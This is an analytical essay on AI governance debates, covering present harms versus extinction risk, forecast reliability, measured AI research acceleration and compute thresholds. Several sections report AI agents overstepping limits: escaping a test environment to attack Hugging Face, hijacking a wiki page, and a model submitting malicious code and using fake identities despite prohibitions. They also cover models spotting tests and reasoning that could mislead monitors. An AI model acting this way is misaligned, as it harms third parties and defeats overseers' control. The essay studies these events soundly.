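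The largest change is in how Narayanan states his own position. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, he said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He does not think one is close. In August he and Kapoor argued in an essay that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, though they described this as early evidence from two case studies. But Narayanan accepts that agents may soon overcome such limits, and he now puts more weight on the human judgement needed between tasks. As long as people supply that judgement, they have chances to notice problems and intervene.

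AI research that ran in a closed loop, without those human decisions, could remove this safeguard. Narayanan calls such a loop a more important and more tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. His view is close to that of Casar and Khanna, who want to ban self-improvement without human control, although he has not endorsed their proposals. He also gives "premature" a definite meaning by identifying a development that could justify intervention. A government that accepted his test would need to know how much of a lab's research was running without people. Narayanan was commenting on a chart that Anthropic had published voluntarily, which showed the highest level of automation still at zero.

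## The case for putting present harms first

Other critics object to building policy around superintelligence at all, because they think lawmakers should first protect the people whom companies are already harming with AI.

This dispute became public in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Within days, the paper's four listed authors had disowned the letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) accused the letter's signatories of worrying about imaginary "powerful digital minds" while companies did real damage. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build products. They also said synthetic text and images were spreading prejudice and making it harder to know what was true, and that power was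 passing to a few firms. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, called ignoring such harms "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

Gebru and colleagues want the people affected to help write the rules. They mention immigrants under automated surveillance at borders, gig workers, artists whose work companies take, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering AI outputs. Others would add people harmed by fraud, discrimination and unsafe chatbots. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's complaint that researchers debate mass unemployment and human extinction but rarely chatbot addiction.

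The four authors would also require companies to label synthetic media and disclose their training data and the design of their models, and would hold them accountable for what their products do. These duties would apply regardless of the size of the training run, and enforcing them would not require predicting superintelligence.

People who would put present harms first argue that these harms are more certain than extinction, that talk of extinction distracts from them, and that AI companies gain from that talk. Each claim could be true without the others.

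### Are present harms more certain?

Present harms are more certain in the sense that they have already happened. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* points out that researchers have rigorously studied these harms and proposed remedies, while forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach. A legislator who wants to regulate facial recognition can hear from people it has misidentified, have the software tested, and check a few years later whether the law helped, none of which is possible for superintelligence.

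But a harm's priority also depends on how bad it is and whether a law would reduce it, as well as how certain it is. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which panelists answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The risks ranged from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue unintended goals, and the panel thought many could have catastrophic outcomes.

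Loss of control over an AI system was hypothetical in 2023 but has since become a present harm. By July 2026, OpenAI's runaway agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, as Millar (2026) recounts in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*. A law limited to harms that have already occurred would now have to deal with loss of control too, although the attack does not show that superintelligence is near.

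Critics in this camp often say that the real problem is that AI works poorly. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. That may well be right, but it offers little reassurance about more capable systems, because a model can misread a patient's records and still be very good at breaking into computers.

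### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample for ideology and gender.

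Three groups each read five headlines with opening lines, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

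The table shows how existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. A dash means that Hoes and Gilardi report no result for that measure.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
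| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 percent level, 69 tests would produce three or four false positives even if no effect were real, so each result has to meet a stricter standard.

In most of these comparisons, people who read about extinction became slightly more worried about immediate harms, if their views changed at all. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted p-value of 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). It did not recur in the larger third study, whose published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. A true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is therefore unlikely. Participants also thought AI was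 more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post by a writer who takes extinction seriously, goes too far in treating this as proof that the distraction claim is false. A participant can raise one rating without lowering another, but a legislature that spends a day on superintelligence cannot spend the same day on hiring software. Reading five headlines once is also different from seeing years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

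Talk of extinction may not move most people much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns based on it have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They conclude, from earlier evidence and their own test of messages on 1,063 people, that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote before the alarm of September 2026, which may have changed how people respond. If they are right, even advocates of a halt have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

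### What have legislators done?

The claim that future risks distract from present harms matters more for governments, but the evidence there is thinner. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that political attention in the US, the UK and the EU is concentrated on speculative future systems. Its examples include the British taskforce on extreme risks that became part of the AI Security Institute, and the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. These examples show that governments have taken up future risks, but not that they have neglected present ones. According to the essay itself, the AI Act also tries to regulate present harms.

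Recent American laws don't fit the claim well either. No bill to ban superintelligence has passed, but in 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. California's governor signed SB 243 two weeks after signing SB 53, the state's law on frontier models. SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. So lawmakers can work on both. They might still have done more about present harms if nobody had been discussing extinction. To find out, someone would need to compare hearing time, staff and budgets before and after 2023.

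The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* (2025) that fear of extinction has narrowed the policy debate to whether AI should go faster or slower, leaving out broader questions about how AI develops and what it does to society. Gebru and colleagues had already made the same objection to the pause letter, denying that society's only choice was how fast to develop AI.

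Sanders's data-centre moratorium is a partial counterexample. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented it as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity", according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Yet most of its conditions for resuming construction are older labour, consumer and environmental demands, and fear of superintelligence provided a new way to advance them.

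### Who gains from the fear?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Goudarzi, 2023). In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes extinction as a story that the industry itself has imposed.

Gebru offers an explanation in her interview with Duran, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026). She hears a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She thinks OpenAI and Anthropic amplified the message because they wanted defence contracts and were preparing to sell shares to the public. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she calls the result "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. She says the companies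 lobby to police themselves so that courts will not hold them liable under existing laws.

The AI Now Institute adds that warnings about all-powerful AI attract users and investors, and encourage an arms race in which the US must keep the technology from China. It sees a precedent in the 1980s, when hopes of new military abilities and fear of Japanese dominance led the Reagan administration to spend a billion dollars on general advances in AI. The programme failed even by its own standards.

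The companies' behaviour partly supports Gebru. Millar notes that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed an agreement with the White House, but it was voluntary, much like the self-policing Gebru describes. Sanders writes in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* that the industry has spent more than $185 million to keep the government from acting. An industry might behave this way if it wanted the prestige of building something dangerous without being bound by strict laws.

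It is harder to explain the campaign for a compute cap this way, because a cap would stop the leading companies' main project. Gebru's account is also hard to test, because she treats opposite decisions as signs of the same motive. She told Duran that the companies had amplified the danger as they prepared to sell shares, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to sell them.

Proof that AI executives warn of danger out of self-interest would not show that the danger is imaginary. Companies that sell burglar alarms benefit from fear of burglary, but burglaries still happen. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, accept that the executives may be serving themselves but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

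### Where the two agendas meet and part

Much of the practical work would be the same whichever danger came first.

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Find discrimination and unsafe advice | Find dangerous abilities before release |
| Incident reporting | Shows where fraud and injuries are occurring | Shows early failures of control |
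| Liability | Compensates victims and makes companies more careful | Makes companies more careful, but nobody could collect after an extinction |
| Disclosure of model design | Helps outsiders find the causes of harm | Helps inspectors, but publication could spread better training methods |
| Compute cap | Does nothing about small models or those already in use | Limits the training of more capable models |

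The agendas differ most on the compute cap. Suppose an employer screens job applicants with a model trained on 10²⁰ FLOP, and the model unfairly rejects older people. Even the draft treaty with the lowest threshold would begin oversight only at ten times that much compute. The bill by Sanders and Casar would not cover the model either, because the model does only one job. Under a halt, the employer could keep using the model indefinitely. Conversely, a law against discrimination in hiring would not slow a company automating its own AI research.

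The two sides disagree about publication. Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose how they design their models, while supporters of research restrictions want to keep methods that make training cheaper from spreading. A law could require disclosure to inspectors only, but then the affected communities and independent researchers would have to trust the inspectors. The two sides also disagree about export controls, which the draft treaties use to enforce a halt and the AI Now Institute criticises as a product of arms-race thinking.

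Some people have tried to combine work on present harms with work on future risks. The youth organisation Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute published a joint letter supporting AI licensing to address "both present harms and emerging threats". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways existing systems could worsen other threats to humanity's survival, so reducing present harms might also reduce those risks. Fabrizio Gilardi reached a similar conclusion from the survey experiments, telling the University of Zurich that public debate should not be "either-or".

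### Harm that nobody can undo

The main reply to the present-harms view comes from risk management. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

For a rough standard he looks to commercial aviation, with about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year:

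3 ÷ (100,000 × 365) ≈ 1 in 12 million

Price rounds this to one in 10 million and treats it as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could end the species. By that standard, critics would have to show that catastrophe was extremely improbable, rather than just call it speculative. An obvious objection is that anyone could then block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable but replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

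The irreversibility of extinction strengthens his case. If a law on hiring software turns out badly, legislators can amend it and compensate some of the victims, but after an extinction nobody would be left to correct the mistake. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) concludes from this that governments must ban the development of more powerful AI.

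Price does not go that far, and wants governments to deal with near and distant risks together. A low bar for taking a risk seriously is a reason to investigate and prepare for it, but it does not show which precautions would do more good than harm. Other outcomes besides extinction would also be hard to reverse. If a few companies became powerful enough to write their own rules, as Gebru fears, later governments might be unable to take that power back, so Price's principle would also be a reason to act early against concentrated corporate power.

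## How strong is the evidence of danger?

Price's case for taking an AI catastrophe seriously depends on experts giving it a probability that is far from tiny. Scher and colleagues similarly base their argument for a halt on a 10 percent chance of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore such estimates. If they are right, the case for severe controls has to rest mainly on what AI systems have done, and a good deal of evidence on that emerged in 2026.

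### Where a probability could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor apply their liberal principle to forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that officials who restrict people's freedom because of a forecast must be able to explain it to them. A forecaster could defend a probability by citing past cases, a theory or a good record of judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can support a probability of human extinction.

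An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no obvious reference class. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or to lose control of it.

With a good theory, people can estimate the risk of a disaster that has no recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones happen. Physicists can work out roughly how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. With AI, the main unknowns are technical progress and how governments respond to it, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

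That leaves the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions about events of every degree of likelihood. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1 percent, so she exaggerates the rarest events. Only about one event in a hundred is that rare, and under a common scoring rule the exaggeration costs her about 0.01 points each time. Luck makes both scores vary much more than that:

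average cost of exaggerating ≈ 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 points per forecast

random error in the average score after N forecasts ≈ √(0.1 ÷ N)

A forecaster would have to make around 100 million forecasts for the random error in their score to fall well below the penalty for overestimating a small risk. Somebody who puts the probability of AI extinction at 1 percent when the true figure is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record.

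Exaggeration is easier to detect than the example suggests, because a checker could examine the 1 percent forecasts separately. If a forecaster gives 1 percent to 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, she has probably been exaggerating, since accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). But this would test her only on ordinary rare events, such as bankruptcies or floods, and her skill at forecasting those may not extend to human extinction, which is the reference class problem again.

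Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they then work among others who believe it. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which makes it safer to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons forecasters might guess too low. In their view, only the people who want to restrict others have to justify their estimates.

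### Does uncertainty favour doing nothing?

Defenders of forecasting reply that anyone who calls the risk negligible has also made a forecast, but without a number nobody can check it. Numbers also help people find out where they disagree. Suppose a sceptic sees a 1 percent chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and a worried researcher sees an 80 percent chance. If the attack happens, the sceptic has much more to reconsider than the researcher does.

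Forecasts can be useful even when precedents are poor. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70 percent, while some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of a crowd learning from news, but wars have far more precedents than extinction by AI, and this question was settled within weeks.

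A reader raised a more awkward objection in the comments under the essay, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader accepts that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thinks they should also do some good if it is high.

This objection does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the burden of proof. But that argument is about when governments may legitimately restrict people without being able to estimate the risk, and it gives no reason to think the danger is small. A person can accept all of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms of the forecasts and still believe that AI is very dangerous.

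### What people answer when asked

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. The table gives each group's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Half of the answers fall between the lower and upper quartiles.

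| Who answered | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |
| College graduates, asked for a percentage | – | 2% | – |
| College graduates, asked to complete "1 in X" | – | 1 in 30 million | – |

The last two rows come from the same pool of people. For the second version, the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and the median answer fell by a factor of 600,000. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first numbers that come to mind. People rarely use percentages below one, while "1 in X" makes them think of lotteries. The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it is hard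 to tell which mattered more. The respondents were also members of the public, and experts who have thought about the question for years may be less easily swayed.

Surveys also differ in their questions. Respondents to the 2023 conference survey that Scher and colleagues cite were asked to assume that AI came to outperform humans at every task. The tournament's question did not include that assumption, so its lower numbers do not contradict the survey. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people worried about AI may have been more willing to answer the conference survey.

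An estimate of AI risk can be too low or too high. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He reasoned that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6 percent. But a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next, so the result was much too low. Estimates of AI catastrophe often multiply the probabilities of several steps in the same way. Trying to be modest can make an estimate too high. titotal imagines someone who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5 percent chance of a giant eruption within 50 years, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

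Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to general views of the world that had little to do with AI. The participants' answers show that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they are poor evidence of its size and cannot establish whether the risk is 10 percent or one in 100,000. The participants also answered before the events of 2026.

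### AI's effect on the speed of AI research

A fast feedback loop in research is central to the fear of superintelligence and is easier to measure than the chance of extinction. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let a small METR team study its benchmark scores, training compute and staffing, and interview about fifteen employees. METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

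METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those that a computer can grade. Its main measure, an internal index of benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

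The estimated size of the speed-up depends on the method and on which models are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses, and fell to 1.4 when the researchers included other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the result as grim news, but concedes that the results for Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump in ability with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear when its unreleased models are included.

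Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, one unit a year each. To double the total from two units to four with compute still adding one, methods must add three, so they have to improve three times as fast.
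2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives both equal weight, progress rises with the square root of labour. Going three times as fast then takes 3², or nine, times as much labour.
3. The easy discoveries come first, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess is about ten times.

This would be as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside the company. But the tenfold figure comes from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, but in May METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

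Cotra writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but it understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

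By OpenAI's own measurements, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. In September, the company judged in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also found that agents were succeeding more often at increasingly complex tasks. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), describes their performance as still uneven.

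People still choose and direct these tasks. To see why that matters, imagine a project of ten tasks, each relying on the one before, in which nobody corrects the failures. If an agent succeeded at half of such tasks, or at nine in ten, its chance of finishing the project would be:

0.50¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000

0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or about 1 in 3

Agents can retry and catch some of their own mistakes, so their real odds would be better than this. The calculation still shows why people would remain essential if agents failed half the time, and how quickly that could change as agents improved. OpenAI cautioned in September that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of coding and experiments, and that people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

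The two companies' figures make a fast feedback loop more plausible than it was in 2025, but they do not show that one has begun. Nor are they direct evidence about whether a more capable system would escape control. They are, however, a reason not to wait for experts to agree on timing. Narayanan and Kapoor trust forecasts of technical milestones more than forecasts of extinction, but this development surprised specialists. Mowshowitz notes that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

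### Agents that attacked real targets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, and some of them took actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

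AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs of the exercise it reviewed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten came from Mythos 5, in 43 attempts. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the models' hacking safeguards off, and it accepts that these choices partly enabled the behaviour. The exercise therefore cannot show how often such actions would occur in ordinary use.

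Mythos 5 may have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the episode without internet access. They edited the model's notes on its work so far to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The extra information made the model more likely to say, when questioned separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked every time they let it continue the task. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

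A plain prohibition worked in 22 of 25 trials, which is much better than nothing but far less reliable than a bank's security software would need to be. Other models also showed the gap between answers and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that deception is an engineering problem that monitoring can help to solve. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it, and that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed a similar case for this reason. But the model was trying to complete the exercise it had been given. It went past the limits to do so, but the episode does not show a system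 with a lasting aim of its own that resists correction.

Newer models did better, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack at all in the recreated episode. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected a test of its alignment. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too readily. A study listed in METR's *Notes* in November compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of capability, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Good results on alignment tests are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they used to be, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test.

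Severe cases seem to be rare. After four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during hacking tests, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incidents as serious. All four occurred in tests built by one partner, which had told the model it was offline, although a configuration error had left it connected.

The attack on Hugging Face in July is harder to attribute to a lenient test, because OpenAI's agents first had to break out of their testing environment. OpenAI paused some of its training in response, Kahn reports. In early September, evidence emerged that another group of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. OpenAI had not disclosed this, which suggests that the public may not hear of every failure. Of the two incidents, the attack on Hugging Face is the better evidence that agents can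 defeat a barrier their developer meant to hold. OpenAI regained control, however, and neither case shows that agents could have kept going against a determined effort to stop them.

METR had considered that possibility in the spring, after gaining access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Progress Report* (2026), it judged that the companies' own agents could plausibly set up a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that keep working without anyone knowing, and might have reasons to try. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going on a scale that could threaten a country, let alone humanity.

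### What would change minds

The 2026 evidence is strong enough to show that AI can contribute to its own development and that companies do not reliably keep their agents within bounds. The argument that this could lead to catastrophe still concerns systems that do not exist. Some observations over the next few years could make that argument more or less convincing.

| Question | Would strengthen the case for severe controls | Would weaken it |
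|---|---|---|
| Is AI research speeding itself up? | The pace rises again, at several companies and on tasks that are hard to grade | The pace falls back despite heavier use of AI |
| Can agents do research without people? | They choose, run and check whole projects | Success on longer projects levels off, and people still make the main choices |
| Do agents stay within limits? | They break clear prohibitions in ordinary use, with safeguards on | They respect limits in tests they cannot tell from real work |
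| Can people stop an agent that goes wrong? | Agents hide from or resist attempts to shut them down | Developers quickly catch and stop misbehaving agents in realistic, unannounced drills |

Narayanan has accepted that a closed research loop would change his view. Advocates of a halt would be harder to reassure, because they fear a system far more capable than its developers, and good behaviour from a weaker system shows little about how that one would behave. Evidence that researchers could read a model's goals from its inner workings and predict how it would act in new situations would address their worry more directly than any number of years without an incident.

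Outsiders may not see the most important evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Chan and Huamani report that METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company and read METR's full assessment.

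## Does a limit on training compute limit what AI can do?

Outsiders can count a company's chips far more easily than they can judge how much of its research is done by AI, which makes training compute an attractive thing to limit. But a limit works only as long as the models below it are reliably less dangerous than the models above it.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker made the first full case against relying on compute. She called the thresholds in American and European rules "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

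Her main evidence was that small models were overtaking large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. These comparisons overstate the problem somewhat, because a smaller model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. By the formula 6 × P × D, a model a tenth the size that learns from ten times as much text takes the same compute.

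Hooker also objects that no government had explained why it chose a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than some other number, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Another of Hooker's objections is that compute thresholds do not account for safeguards, so two models with the same training compute count as equally risky even if the developer taught only one of them to refuse dangerous requests.

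Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised real difficulties but misjudged the purpose of thresholds. Their argument for using compute as a first filter supports requiring developers to report and test models, but not a cap, because a cap forbids a model before anyone can test it.

Another defense of thresholds was that the leading language models had always been those with the most training compute. The news site Transformer made this argument in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* when GPT-4 was the best model, but the pattern has since weakened. The pairs below come from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft international agreement. Most of the compute figures are outside estimates.

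| Earlier model | Later model | Time between them | Later model's training compute | Later model's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | gpt-oss-20b | Five years | About the same | Much better |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.5 months | About a tenth | Better |
| Grok 3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About a week | Roughly a tenth | Similar |
| Grok 4 | GPT-5 | About a month | About a fifth | Similar |

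The two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, fall on either side of the draft agreement's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The newer one took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so inspectors could have approved it. The older one was less capable but took about ten times as much, so it would have been illegal.

More training compute still generally gives a better model if a developer keeps its methods and data the same. But compute is not a reliable way to compare models from different companies or different years, which are the comparisons a regulator has to make.

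### Getting more from the same training

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which assesses 20 ways to monitor or control AI through its chips, updates Hooker's criticism. Several methods that a training limit does not cover have become more important since Hooker wrote.

The most important way to improve an AI's performance without more training compute is to use more compute for inference, when the model is answering. A model often gives better answers if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Epoch AI estimates that, for early reasoning models, the benefit on some science and mathematics tests was roughly equal to that of a tenfold increase in training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a training-compute threshold could therefore match models above it. The gains level off, and a GPT-4-level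 model might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. But on one test, performance was still rising after a 10,000-fold increase.

Long reasoning is expensive for a company with a billion users, but cheap for someone with a single important problem. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a thousand attempts of a million tokens each would take:

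2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ × 10³ = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This much computing is one five-thousandth of the draft agreement's cap on training. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the agreement would leave unmonitored, could do it in about nine hours at 40 percent of top speed. A regulator could add inference to the count, but then the same model would be legal or illegal depending on how somebody used it.

Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Regulators could count the teacher's compute as well, as Aguirre proposes, if they knew which teacher the developer had used. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it doesn't produce abilities beyond those of the strongest teacher. It therefore undermines a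 policy of keeping today's abilities scarce much more than a policy of preventing new ones.

Fine-tuning an existing model takes even less compute, typically less than 1 percent of what the original training used. According to research that Ansari cites, fine-tuning is too widespread for regulators to track.

Compute limits are also hard to apply to small specialised models. Biden's 2023 order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker reports that one such model soon exceeded it sixfold without appearing much riskier than its predecessors. The lower threshold did not cover general models that had learned some biology. This is a serious weakness in a policy against biological weapons, but it matters less here because a model that only analyses proteins is not a candidate for superintelligence.

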